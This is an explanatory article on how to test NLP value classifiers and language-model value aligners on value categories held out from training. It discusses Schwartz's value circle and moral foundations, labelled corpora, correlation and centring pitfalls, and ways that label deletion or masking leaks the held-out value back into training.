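# Testing value classifiers and aligners on value categories removed from training

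## Value taxonomies and what removing a category tests

Value classification is a branch of natural language processing in which a model labels texts with the human values they express, such as security, tradition or fairness. The labels come from a value taxonomy, a fixed list of value categories with definitions, usually drawn up by psychologists for survey research. Suppose a research group takes the best-known taxonomy, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, deletes every security label from its training data and trains a classifier on what remains. The group then tests whether the classifier labels this invented sentence about border control as expressing security: "Without stricter checks at the border, the smuggling networks will keep growing."

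Suppose security is the held-out value, the category that researchers remove from training and use only for testing. The other categories are the retained values. A person given the definition of security could probably recognise a sentence that expresses it without having seen a labelled example. If the classifier can do the same for hundreds of sentences, it may have learned something general about how texts express values. But there may be a simpler explanation. The training data may have included many sentences about borders under another label, and the classifier may assign security to any sentence that mentions a border.

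A sentence's topic doesn't determine which value it expresses. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes two sentences from a single document on migration. In the first, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards, and annotators labeled it "security". In the second, a commissioner concedes that irregular arrivals need better handling. Annotators labeled this one "compliance with rules", although it sounds much more like border control than the first does. A classifier that answers "security" whenever migration comes up gets the first right and the second wrong.

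### Classifiers and aligners

A value classifier is a model that predicts which values a text expresses, supports or violates. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition in which teams ran their systems on the same data, uses a typical format. The system takes a sentence and outputs two confidence scores between 0 and 1 for each of nineteen values, one for the sentence presenting the value as attained and one for presenting it as constrained. If the two scores add up to at least 0.5, the value counts as present, and the higher score determines whether it is labelled attained or constrained. For the smuggling sentence, a good classifier might return 0.1 and 0.7 for security in society, which means present and constrained, and scores near 0 for pleasure.

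The task is hard even when no category is removed from training. The competition scored systems by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The top system averaged 0.39 over the nineteen values and reached 0.49 on security in society, where random guessing got 0.14. So anyone who holds out security in society should compare the result with about 0.49 rather than with a perfect score.

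A value aligner is a method that makes a language model act on stated values. It may be a prompt, fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs). It takes a language model and a statement of values, often with training examples, and changes how the model responds. Suppose a user asks whether a town should put cameras in its main square. If instructed to put security first, the model recommends the cameras and mentions the loss of privacy as a drawback, but if instructed to put personal freedom first, it recommends against them.

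Recognising a value in somebody else's text and acting on that value are different abilities, and a good score on one is weak evidence for the other.

### Schwartz's values

Schwartz defined basic values in 1992 as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles for a person or group. His original list has ten values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same range of values into nineteen and tested the finer list on 6,059 people in ten countries. The table gives both lists in the theory's order, which is circular, so the last row is next to the first.

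| Higher-order group | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action) | Self-direction: thought; self-direction: action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation (excitement, novelty, challenge) | Stimulation |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure) | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards) | Achievement |
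| Self-enhancement | Power (status, control over people and resources) | Power: dominance; power: resources |
| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | Part of power | Face (public image) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability of self and society) | Security: personal; security: societal |
| Conservation | Tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Tradition |
| Conservation | Conformity (restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms) | Conformity: rules; conformity: interpersonal |
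| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | Part of tradition | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (welfare of people close to one) | Benevolence: caring; benevolence: dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (welfare of all people and of nature) | Universalism: concern; universalism: nature; universalism: tolerance |

The order reflects how values combine in decisions. Values that people can pursue together are neighbours on the circle, and values that they tend to trade off lie across from each other. Defying an authority, for example, expresses self-direction and is compatible with stimulation, but it gives up some conformity. Steinert (2023) explains in *Psychology and Value* that security and tradition are close because both involve order, self-restriction and a reluctance to change. Related values form four higher-order groups, with openness to change opposed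 to conservation and self-transcendence opposed to self-enhancement. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience both conflicts. He also calls some conflicts between single values near-universal, such as power against universalism and tradition against hedonism.

Schwartz and colleagues warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so a value may not conflict most with the one directly opposite it. They also call the position of universalism: nature uncertain, because it swapped places with benevolence in more than half of the analyses of one earlier questionnaire. How strongly neighbouring values correlate in survey answers is a separate empirical question.

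Schwartz has held since 1992 that values form a circular continuum and that the boundaries between them are arbitrary. This is the theory's most awkward feature for a test that removes categories, because deleting a category's labels leaves some of its meaning in the neighbouring categories. If security is removed, for example, face still includes a concern with protecting oneself from humiliation. Tradition and conformity to rules also overlap with societal security, which they sit next to because all three contribute to social order.

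How finely a taxonomy divides values also affects how hard the test is. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who cared about societal security were much more likely to see immigration as harmful, while caring about personal security did not predict this view. The smuggling sentence therefore belongs under societal security. Removing only that value would leave personal security in the training data. Touché's guidelines distinguish the two by whether the safety at stake is that of individuals, family and friends or that of a wider group, so this would be a far easier test than removing both. From here on, "security" means both values.

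### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004, starts from moral intuitions, whereas Schwartz's theory starts from life goals. It traces moral attitudes to five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (sometimes called "sanctity"). Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice, such as care with harm or loyalty with betrayal, so *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) uses ten moral elements. Researchers usually call care and fairness the individualising foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

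In 2012 Haidt argued for adding liberty, the protection of individual freedom against coercion, to the list. A later revision splits fairness into equality (treating people the same) and proportionality (giving people what they have earned). None of these foundations is security, so the border-control test has no direct counterpart here. The smuggling sentence would probably fall under authority, if anywhere. Removing one of the original five foundations takes away a fifth of that taxonomy, while removing one of Schwartz's nineteen values takes away about a twentieth.

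### The labelled texts

Four collections come up again and again in work on these taxonomies.

| Corpus | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Touché23-ValueEval | 9,324 arguments from six sources | 54 values in 20 categories |
| ValuesML, the source of the ValueEval'24 data | 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and political manifestos, in nine languages | 19 values, each attained or constrained |
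| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 35,108 tweets from seven domains | 10 (a virtue and a vice for each foundation) |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits | 8, with equality and proportionality in place of fairness |

Reported corpus sizes differ between papers. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of sixteen labelled datasets with a prompting method, lists 34,987 tweets and 17,886 Reddit comments under the same corpus names. The label sets also differ. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) uses twenty categories, while the refined theory has nineteen. It also labels whole arguments (a conclusion, a premise and a stance for or against), while ValuesML labels single sentences. A result for "security" on one of these two corpora therefore can't be assumed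 to hold on the other.

Value labels are very unevenly distributed in ValuesML. Yeste and Rosso report that about half of its sentences carry no value and only about 6% carry more than one. Societal security is among the most frequent labels, while humility and hedonism are among the rarest. The top ValueEval'24 system scored an F1 of 0.00 on humility even with humility in its training data, so removing that category from training would reveal little.

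### What the other splits test

A valid test of a classifier keeps something out of training, usually texts. ValuesML puts all the sentences of a document in the same split, so a good score supports the claim that the classifier works on new documents of the same sort, for values it was trained on.

Holding out whole topics is a stricter test. In Touché23-ValueEval, 7,368 arguments come from one source and share 71 conclusions, about a hundred arguments per conclusion. With a random split, nearly every test argument would have shared its conclusion with arguments in the training set. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues therefore kept all arguments with the same conclusion in the same split, and they dropped 651 arguments from the older dataset because their conclusions appeared in the new test set. A good score is then evidence that the classifier works on controversies absent from its training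 data. The Twitter corpus allows a broader version of this test, since a researcher can train on six of its domains and test on the seventh.

Researchers can also hold out annotators. People disagree about which values a text expresses, and a classifier may learn the habits of the people who labelled its training data. If it also matches other people's labels, that supports the claim that it agrees with readers in general, or at least with more of them.

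In all of these tests the classifier has trained on examples of security. Only removing the category tests whether it can handle a value for which it has no examples. But if the security sentences in the test come from the same newspapers and migration debates as the training sentences, a good score is not evidence that the classifier can handle new topics. A researcher who wants to claim that it handles both new values and new topics has to remove both the category and the test topics from training.

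### Getting an answer about a value with no examples

Most value classifiers cannot take the test at all. Yeste and Rosso train DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model of the kind that researchers use for labelling text, with one fixed output per value. The model turns the sentence into a vector *h*. For each value *k* it has its own weights *w*ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ, and it computes

*p*ₖ = σ(*w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ),

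where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In training, each labelled sentence moves *w*ₖ by an amount proportional to (*y*ₖ − *p*ₖ)*h*, where *y*ₖ is 1 if the annotators marked the value and 0 if they didn't.

If a researcher removes security by deleting its output, the model gives no score for it. If the researcher keeps the output and sets *y*ₖ to 0 for every sentence, every update pushes *p*ₖ down, and the model learns to answer "no" every time. If the researcher leaves security out of the updates, *w*ₖ stays at its random starting values and the model's answers for security are noise. None of these results shows what the model has learned about values in general, because the model has no input that specifies which value to look for.

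A value-conditioned model takes the name or definition of a value as input along with the text and returns an answer for that pair. The model therefore uses the same weights for every value, including any that were not in training.

The most direct method is to put the value's definition in a prompt. Yeste and Rosso gave three large language models the names of the nineteen values with one-line definitions and asked for a list of the values in the target sentence, or "NONE". The best model reached a macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores over all values) of 0.241, against 0.314 for the best DeBERTa classifier. That is respectable for models with no training on the task, though they were also given extra passages about the values, as was the best DeBERTa classifier. To test security as a held-out value, a researcher would fine-tune such a model on the retained values and their definitions,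 then prompt it with the definition of security.

It is unclear how much a model uses a category's definition. Chen and colleagues found that adding definitions to their prompt for moral foundations brought no significant gain over the names alone. On a less familiar taxonomy, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, the prompt with definitions performed best on four of seven dimensions. They suggest that pretraining may have included less of that taxonomy's data. If so, a model that does well on "security" may be relying on the word's everyday meaning rather than the definition.

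A classifier can take value definitions as input without being value-conditioned. Yeste and Rosso gave DeBERTa passages about the values, including definitions, alongside each document, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.285 to 0.314. When they replaced the relevant passages with random ones from the same collection, it still reached 0.311, so very little of the gain depended on the passages being relevant. The classifier also kept its nineteen fixed outputs throughout.

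A second way is to recast the question as entailment. Entailment models estimate whether a premise implies a hypothesis. Here the premise is the text, and the hypothesis is "This text expresses a concern for safety and stability in society." The researcher trains on hypotheses about the retained values and tests on hypotheses about security. The word "expresses" matters because a sentence can be about a thing without valuing it. Under Touché's guidelines, for example, a mention of budgets or costs doesn't by itself make a sentence an appeal to power over resources. Similarly, a report on the border agency's staffing could be about security without necessarily valuing it.

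The method that takes the least compute is to measure similarity. A model converts the text and the description of the value into vectors, and the answer is yes if the vectors are close enough. Yeste and Rosso's experiments give a rough idea of how well this works, because they used similarity to pick the two passages nearest to the input from 58 about Schwartz's values. The passages matched the annotators' labels 41.3% of the time, against about 19% by chance, which is clearly better than chance but poor for a classifier. The typical error was again to treat a shared topic as a shared value.

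"Close enough" also needs a cut-off, and there are no labelled security sentences to set it with. The cut-off can make a considerable difference to the score. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), tuning it on validation data raised an otherwise unchanged classifier's score from 0.282 to 0.315.

In this work, Chen and colleagues came closest to testing a held-out moral foundation when they developed their prompt on the original five foundations and then applied it to liberty. On a set of short psychological vignettes, GPT-4o-mini made one error, for an F1 of 0.97. On a second dataset, it did about as well as smaller models trained on that dataset. These results are good evidence that a large language model can recognise liberty when a prompt names it. But they don't show whether training on five foundations helps with a sixth, because the researchers didn't train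 GPT-4o-mini on the other five.

In the same experiments, F1 for authority rose from 0.21 when the prompt requested the foundations one at a time to 0.43 when it requested them all at once. The researchers attributed the gain to relations between the labels. Listing the retained values next to the held-out one lets the model use those relations, so a tester who does this should report it.

### Two questions about aligners

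Two different questions about aligners are easily confused. The first is whether the model follows a new value when told to. Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs of value statements and matching responses for every Schwartz value except security, then instructs it to put security first and asks about the cameras in the square. This repeats the classifier test with behaviour in place of labels. Success is easy to define, because the response should give security the weight that the instruction asked for. Most current language models would follow such an instruction to some extent without this training, so the developer has to compare the trained model with the same model before training, under the same instruction.

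The other question is whether training on some values changes how a model behaves on others without being told to. Here the developer trains the model to favour tradition and conformity, then asks about the cameras without mentioning any value. If the model recommends them more often than it did before training, its behaviour has shifted on a value it wasn't trained on. The three values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so one would expect a shift in that direction, and perhaps a shift away from self-direction, which lies on the far side. Depending on what the developer wanted, the shift could be welcome generalisation or an unwanted side effect, and no change might be the best result.

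After alignment, a model might follow an instruction such as "put security first" exactly but return to its old answers once the instruction is removed. Another might drift towards security on every topic but respond poorly to an explicit request to prioritize it. A company that lets users state their own values should care mostly about how well the model follows such instructions. A developer who trains in a short list of values and then releases the model into situations the list doesn't cover has more reason to worry about how it answers without them.

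## How closely the categories are related

Suppose everyone who cares about tradition cares about security to the same degree. A model that correctly predicts how much these people value tradition will also correctly predict how much they value security, even if it has learned nothing about security. So before removing a category, a researcher should check how well the retained values predict it.

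Evidence of how closely categories are related can come from people's survey answers, the labels annotators give to texts, or the answers of language models. These sources can disagree, and the source closest to the test matters most. A classifier learns from labelled texts, so if tradition and security go together in surveys but rarely in labelled sentences, the survey correlation is a poor guide to how easy the classifier's test will be.

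### What people's answers show

Surveys usually measure Schwartz's values by asking respondents to rate how similar they are to people described in short portraits, such as a person who wants their country to be safe from threats. Researchers can then correlate the scores for two values across respondents. The correlation ranges from −1 (one score is always high when the other is low) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1.

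Differences between age groups give a first indication of how closely the categories are related. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi et al., 2025) used answers from 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. Security, tradition and conformity rise steadily with age, while self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and achievement fall. This fits the theory's opposition between conservation and openness to change. But age-group averages hide most of the variation between individuals, so two values can correlate strongly across age groups and only weakly across people.

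The same researchers also asked 681 people to fill in a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values and rate how similar some of 520 short replies to everyday questions were to their own thoughts. About 46 people rated each reply. For every reply, the researchers correlated the ratings with the raters' scores on each value. When a reply correlated with two values at more than 0.3 in either direction, they counted the steps between those values on the circle.

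The values were 1.59 steps apart on average in the 154 cases where the two correlations had the same sign, and 3.54 steps apart in the 290 cases where the signs differed. Two values picked at random from a ring of ten would be 2.78 steps apart on average. Neighbours made up 62% of the same-sign pairs, compared with the 22% expected from random picking. These people's answers clearly reflect the circle, but with many exceptions. In 19 cases, two neighbouring values had correlations with opposite signs.

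Of the 5,200 correlations between the 520 replies and ten values, 549 passed the researchers' threshold, but chance alone would produce more than 200 such results. Even a reply that participants rated at random will tend to correlate similarly with security and conformity if their scores on those two values are correlated. The step counts therefore mostly reflect how the ten value scores relate to one another among the participants. A tester wants to know this, but a table of correlations between the ten scores would be more useful.

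The overlap between Schwartz's values also appears in the questionnaire's items. Han and colleagues found that each item correlates with 2.62 of the ten values on average, although in principle it measures only one.

Moral foundations theory groups its categories into individualising and binding foundations rather than arranging them in a circle, but the grouping also suggests which categories should correlate. A researcher who holds out loyalty would first check its correlations with authority and purity, the other two binding foundations.

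### How often labels overlap

For labelled texts, the basic measure is co-occurrence, the number of texts that carry both of two labels. Write *n*ᵢ for the number of texts with label *i*, and *n*ᵢⱼ for the number with both *i* and *j*. Then

*P*(*j* | *i*) = *n*ᵢⱼ / *n*ᵢ

is the conditional probability of *j* given *i*, or the share of texts with label *i* that also have label *j*.

*Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) lists how often each value occurs in ValuesML. Tradition occurs in 1.36% of the sentences (about 1,010) and conformity to rules in 6.19% (about 4,595). If, hypothetically, 200 sentences had both labels, about 20% of the tradition sentences would also express conformity to rules, but only about 4% of the conformity sentences would also express tradition. The overlap would then be a useful clue if conformity to rules were the held-out value, but nearly useless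 if tradition were.

The overlap of 200 sentences looks different by other measures. If the labels were independent, about 63 sentences would carry both, so the overlap is more than three times what chance would produce. Yet the correlation between the two labels is only 0.07, because both are absent from most sentences. The two values would therefore look unrelated in a paper that reports only the correlation and close in one that reports only the ratio to chance.

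In the corpus as a whole, 6% of sentences carry more than one of the nineteen labels. If annotators had assigned the labels independently at the same rates, about 11% would. A typical pair of labels therefore occurs together less often than chance would predict, presumably because annotators tend to look for the one value that fits a sentence best.

Co-occurrence is a poor measure of how close two neighbouring categories are. A sentence about border checks could express societal security or conformity to rules, and an annotator who chooses one will often leave out the other. The two labels can therefore share most of their vocabulary and still rarely occur together. A classifier trained on conformity to rules may have seen a lot of border-control language, which a low co-occurrence count would not show.

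Sentence labels are also bad at showing opposition between values. Self-direction in action occurs in 3.52% of sentences and societal security in 8.64%, so the two would overlap in about 226 sentences if they were independent. If they never overlapped, the correlation would still be only −0.06, barely distinguishable from no relation, because both are rare. In a survey, two values that people strongly trade off can have a large negative correlation.

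A classifier's mistakes can fill some of this gap. Before removing any values, the researcher trains a classifier on all of them and counts which wrong labels it assigns. In one of Yeste and Rosso's examples, annotators labeled a sentence about fake advertisements and websites as societal security and conformity to rules, while the classifier labeled it as personal security. Frequent mistakes of this kind suggest that the classifier has trouble distinguishing two categories, even if annotators never assign them together.

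### Whether text labels follow the circle

Yeste and Rosso also tested whether Schwartz's circle helps a classifier. They placed the nineteen values at equal intervals and defined the distance between values *i* and *j* as

*d* = (2/19) · min(|*i* − *j*|, 19 − |*i* − *j*|),

which is 0 for a value and itself and at most 0.95. Societal security is 0.11 from tradition and 0.84 from self-direction in action. Values up to two steps apart count as neighbours, and values more than 0.75 apart count as opposites. The equal spacing is a simplification, given Schwartz's own warning that distances around the circle may be unequal.

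Their main method changes how the trained classifier chooses its final labels, without changing the classifier itself. Normally the classifier decides each label separately, by whether its score passes a cut-off. The new step, a decoder, compares whole sets of labels. For each set, it sums how far each label's score is above its cut-off, adds up to 0.1 for each pair of neighbours, and subtracts 0.2 for each pair of opposites. Suppose societal security is above its cut-off by 0.9 and self-direction in action by 0.15. Separate decisions would keep both. The decoder drops self-direction, because keeping it would add 0.15 but subtract 0.2 for pairing it with its opposite.

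This hardly affected accuracy. The decoder changed the predictions for about 2.5% of the test sentences, and macro-F1 went from 0.2934 to 0.2943, well within noise. The decoder did improve a "geometry cost" that Yeste and Rosso designed, lowering it from 0.563 to 0.548. This metric combines three measures of how the classifier's mistakes are spread around the circle. A decoder with the values in random order and another that used co-occurrence in the training data both left the geometry cost at about 0.563. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the gain comes from the Schwartz ordering itself.

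That is true, but it is weaker evidence about the labels than it sounds, because the cost measures mistakes by their distance on Schwartz's circle, and a decoder built on the same circle starts with an advantage. If the labels followed the circle closely, one might expect F1 to improve too. But F1 had little room to improve in this test, because few sentences have more than one value and the researchers chose the decoder's settings to lower the cost without losing F1.

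In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers penalised the classifier during training for putting probability on values far from the correct ones. The penalty slightly reduced such errors, from 0.134 to 0.131 on their scale. With the values in random order, it reduced them to 0.127, so the true order brought no extra benefit. Before any of these changes, the classifier confused close values a little more often than distant ones, with a correlation of −0.14 between distance and frequency of confusion. The circular order of the values is therefore only weakly present in this corpus.

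In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) also studied larger groups of values. They marked a sentence as expressing conservation if it expressed any conservation value, and did the same for the other higher-order groups. Conservation then covers about 20% of sentences and openness to change about 8%. Their best model for this pair reached an F1 of 0.50 on conservation and 0.34 on openness. Answering "yes" to every sentence would score about 0.33 and 0.15, so the model clearly detects both. It reached 0.53 on self-transcendence and 0.48 on self-enhancement.

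These scores are higher than the average for single values. This might be because the values in a group are expressed in similar language, but merging labels also makes a category more frequent, and frequent categories are easier to score well on. A fair comparison would check whether the real groups score higher than random groups with the same number of values and similar frequencies.

They also tried using the groups as a gate. If the model classified a sentence as not expressing conservation, it could no longer assign security, tradition or any other conservation value. The gated model was never significantly better than the ungated one, and it was significantly worse in four of the eight groupings tested. This is probably because a conservation sentence that the gate misses loses all of its conservation values. That is a good reason not to use gates, but it doesn't show how closely the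 values in a group are related.

### Whether language models reproduce the circle

For an aligner, the relevant relations between values are those in the language model's own behaviour. If a model that shifts towards tradition always shifts towards security as well, holding out security while training on tradition is a weak test. The most direct check would be to have the model answer a value questionnaire as each of many personas, then correlate the answers as one would for people. A researcher could also compare the model's internal representations of two values, which is mainly useful for predicting the side effects of training.

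In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a forty-item questionnaire and then a series of dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. GPT-4o rated how strongly each reply expressed each of the two values. The researchers took their twelve pairs of conflicting values from the circle, so they assumed that the paired values were opposed and could not test it. They also never set neighbouring values against each other.

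Its results still suggest that neighbouring values may shift in opposite directions. Tradition and conformity are neighbours in the same higher-order group, but between the questionnaire and the dilemmas, tradition gained priority in all ten models, by 0.78 points on average, while conformity lost priority in nine of them, by 0.99. When the researchers added time pressure and demanded a binding choice, conformity rose by 0.33 and security by 0.58, but tradition fell by 0.54.

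Part of the first shift may come from the wording. Two of the questionnaire's four tradition items are about religious faith and accepting one's portion in life. A language model may rate these as poor descriptions of itself and still advise a user to respect a family custom. Wording is a weaker explanation for the second shift, since both sets of scores come from dilemmas.

Han and colleagues' results with GPT-4o are mixed. The model scored higher on both conformity (by 0.51) and tradition (by 0.58) when told to answer as a man than when told to answer as a woman. These two neighbouring values therefore moved together, although the difference is a stereotype, since in the European survey the gap on conformity is 0.02 and women score slightly higher on tradition. But when the researchers prompted GPT-4o to hold benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 while its security score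 rose by 1.08. Benevolence and security aren't neighbours, so a researcher who relied on the circle would not have expected the larger effect to be on security.

Relations between categories can also change with training. In an exploratory comparison, Zhang and colleagues put the same pressure on Qwen2.5-32B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Conformity fell by 1.34 in the earlier version and rose by 0.40 in the later one. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single pair of models, but it is a reason to measure the relations in the model being aligned rather than borrow them from another model or from people.

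### How much the retained values predict together

All the measures so far compare values two at a time. But a model can draw on every retained value at once, so the largest single correlation understates the risk. A better warning is the squared multiple correlation, written *R*². It is the share of the held-out value's variance that the best weighted sum of the retained values predicts. With two retained values it is

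*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with the held-out value and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other.

Suppose that security correlates at 0.5 with both tradition and conformity. Either one alone predicts 0.5², or 25%, of the variance in security. Together they would predict 50% if they were unrelated to each other, but if they also correlate at 0.5, they overlap and predict only 33%. A system given people's exact tradition and conformity scores could then account for a third of the variance in security without any training on security itself.

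Opposing values can also help a model predict a held-out value. If security is held out, a correlation of −0.5 with self-direction is as useful as one of 0.5 with tradition, because the model can learn to lower its estimate of security when self-direction is high. Removing security together with all its neighbouring values may therefore still leave it predictable.

*R*² comes out too high in small samples. Even if the retained values are unrelated to the held-out one, the expected *R*² is the number of retained values divided by one less than the number of respondents. With nine retained values and 46 respondents, that is 0.20. With ten respondents it is 1, so Zhang and colleagues' ten models, with one score per value each, could never give a meaningful *R*². Fitting the weights on some respondents and measuring the prediction on others corrects the overestimate.

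On sentence labels, *R*² may instead understate how closely the categories are related. Rare labels have small correlations, so *R*² will usually be low even where one label makes another several times more likely. Studies using sentence labels should therefore report the conditional probabilities and the classifier's confusions alongside *R*². *R*² also measures only how well a weighted sum of the other categories predicts a category, and a neural network may find a more complicated rule that predicts better.

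### The centring problem

Some people rate every value high and others rate every value low, which makes all values look positively related. Researchers who follow Schwartz therefore often centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. The centred scores measure how important each value is to a person compared with their other values.

Centring makes a test that holds out a value unreliable, because each person's centred scores always add up to zero. For example, someone who rates four values 5, 4, 2 and 1 has an average of 3, so their centred scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The last score can be calculated from the first three, as −(2 + 1 − 1) = −2, without knowing what the value is. The squared multiple correlation is therefore exactly 1 for every value, however people rate the values, and a model could predict a held-out value perfectly by subtraction.

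Centring also changes the correlations between pairs. Let there be *k* centred values with the same variance σ², and let *r̄* be their average correlation. The sum of the values is always zero, so its variance is zero too. That variance is made up of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances:

0 = *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r̄*σ², which gives *r̄* = −1/(*k* − 1).

The average correlation between centred values has to be −1/9 (about −0.11) with ten values and −1/18 (about −0.06) with nineteen. With ten values, a correlation of −0.11 between two of them is therefore no evidence that people trade them off, because that is the average for all pairs. Raw scores have the opposite bias, because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, which inflates every correlation.

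Value Portrait centres its scores for language models by subtracting a model's average over all items from its score on each value. An item can count towards several values, so the ten scores don't have to sum to exactly zero, but they are under much the same constraint. The human data also look centred. If they are, a reply's ten correlations should roughly cancel out, and in seven of the published examples they sum to between −0.28 and 0.29. Centring might also explain why the study found almost twice as many opposite-sign pairs as same-sign ones.

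Zhang and colleagues centre the scores twice, first on each model's overall average and then across the ten values within each condition. The resulting priority scores therefore add up to zero, and so do the shifts. When security and conformity rise under pressure, other scores have to fall, even if the model gives those values as much weight as before. The fall in tradition is still informative because the centring doesn't determine which scores fall, but its size depends partly on how the other scores changed.

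A simple way to avoid the exact dependence is to leave the held-out value out of the average. In the example, the three retained ratings average 3.67, so they become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and the held-out rating becomes −2.67. If the person had rated the held-out value 3 instead of 1, the retained scores would be the same and the held-out score would be −0.67. The retained scores no longer determine the held-out score, so *R*² again depends on people's ratings rather than on the arithmetic. Reporting *R*² for raw scores as well would show how much the result depends on the correction.

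Presence labels on texts, such as those in ValuesML and the moral foundations corpora, don't have this problem. Annotators can give a sentence no values, one or several, so the labels don't have to add up to a fixed total. But a researcher can accidentally bring the problem back by dropping all sentences without a value. In ValuesML, any remaining sentence that has none of the other eighteen labels must then express the held-out value, and a model can find it by elimination. Nearly nine in ten of the value-bearing sentences in ValuesML have exactly one value. If the sentences without a value are kept and societal security is held out, a sentence with none of the other eighteen labels expresses it at most 15% of the time.

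## Removing a value from the training data, and how it gets back in

After the security labels are deleted from a corpus, the sentences that had them may stay in training, and so may other labels and definitions that describe security in different words. Leakage is any route by which information about a held-out value reaches the model or its tuning despite the split. It usually makes the test too easy, but some routes make it too hard by teaching the model that security is never the right answer.

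### Texts that express several values

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 sentences, annotators labeled 100 as expressing security. Of those, 60 also express another value, such as tradition, and the other 40 express only security.

The quickest way to remove a value from the training data is to delete its label and keep the texts. Suppose 100 sentences are labeled "security" and 60 of them also have other labels. After the deletion, the other 40 have no labels, so they look just like sentences that express no value. The harm depends on the form of the model's answers. If the model writes a list of values or "NONE", its training answer is "NONE" for the 40 and a list without security for the 60, so all 100 sentences train it to reject security. A value-conditioned model, which answers one question per value, is harmed less because the researcher can leave out the questions about security.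 But the right answer to every remaining question about the 40 sentences is "no", so the model may learn to answer "no" to any question about a text on border checks or crime.

The problem would be worse in ValuesML, where fewer sentences have a second label. By Yeste and Rosso's counts, about 79% of the labels in its training data are the only label in their sentence. If the same share holds for societal security, deleting that label would turn about 3,000 training sentences into examples of "no value". About one in eight "no value" examples would then be a sentence about societal security.

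Deleting only the security label can leave sentences that express security in the training data as false negatives. A researcher can check whether this affects the results by training one model with the label deleted and another with those sentences removed. If the first model scores much worse on security, the false negatives are the likely cause.

Deleting all 100 texts avoids the false negatives, but it also removes 60 examples of other values. The values that occur with security most often lose the most examples. If tradition had 20 examples and 12 of them also expressed security, only 8 would be left. A poor score on security might then mean only that the classifier had too little training. Comparing its scores on the retained values before and after the deletion shows how much losing those examples hurt the classifier.

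A third method keeps the texts and masks the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

*L* = Σₛ Σₖ *m*ₖ · ℓ(*y*ₛₖ, *p*ₛₖ).

Here ℓ is the error on value *k* for sentence *s*, and *m*ₖ is 1 for retained values and 0 for the held-out one. The model's answers about security no longer affect its training, so there are no false negatives, and all 60 examples of other values remain.

Masking a value requires a separate answer for each value. A model that lists values has no separate term for security that can be masked, because leaving security off the list counts as answering that it is absent. The researcher would have to ask about each value individually, which is slow. *Eric Fromm at Touché* (Mishra and Morren, 2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning on the ValueEval'24 data. Asking about one value at a time took three to four hours per value with GPT-3.5 and seven to eight with Llama 3.

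Masking also leaves the 100 security sentences in training, and a model can benefit from examples of a class even without their labels. The best evidence comes from zero-shot learning, the branch of image recognition in which a model has to recognise classes it has no labelled examples of. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) tested one method with and without unlabelled images of the test classes. Adding the images raised accuracy from 80.4% to 94.9% on a dataset of animals and from 56.6% to 63.8% on a dataset of birds. That method guesses labels for the extra images and learns from its guesses, so a classifier with a masked loss would probably gain much less. Still, a researcher who uses masking should report that the model trained on unlabelled security sentences.

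A compromise is to mask the loss and delete the 40 sentences that express only security. The table compares the four methods on the invented corpus.

| Method | Texts kept | Examples of other values lost | False negatives for security | Security texts still in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the label | 1,000 | 0 | 40 as "no value"; all 100 if the model writes lists | 100 |
| Delete the texts | 900 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
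| Mask the loss | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mask the loss and delete the 40 | 960 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Deleting the texts is safest when enough training data would remain. For rare values, the compromise in the last row is probably better.

### Security sentences that the deletion misses

These counts assume that the researcher can find every security sentence, but the file format alone can cause a script to miss some. When annotators could not tell whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, Touché's label files have 0.5 in both of that value's columns. A script that deletes only sentences with a 1 in either security column would leave these in training. The corpus also comes in its original languages and in English translation, so anyone who trains on both versions has to delete each security sentence from both.

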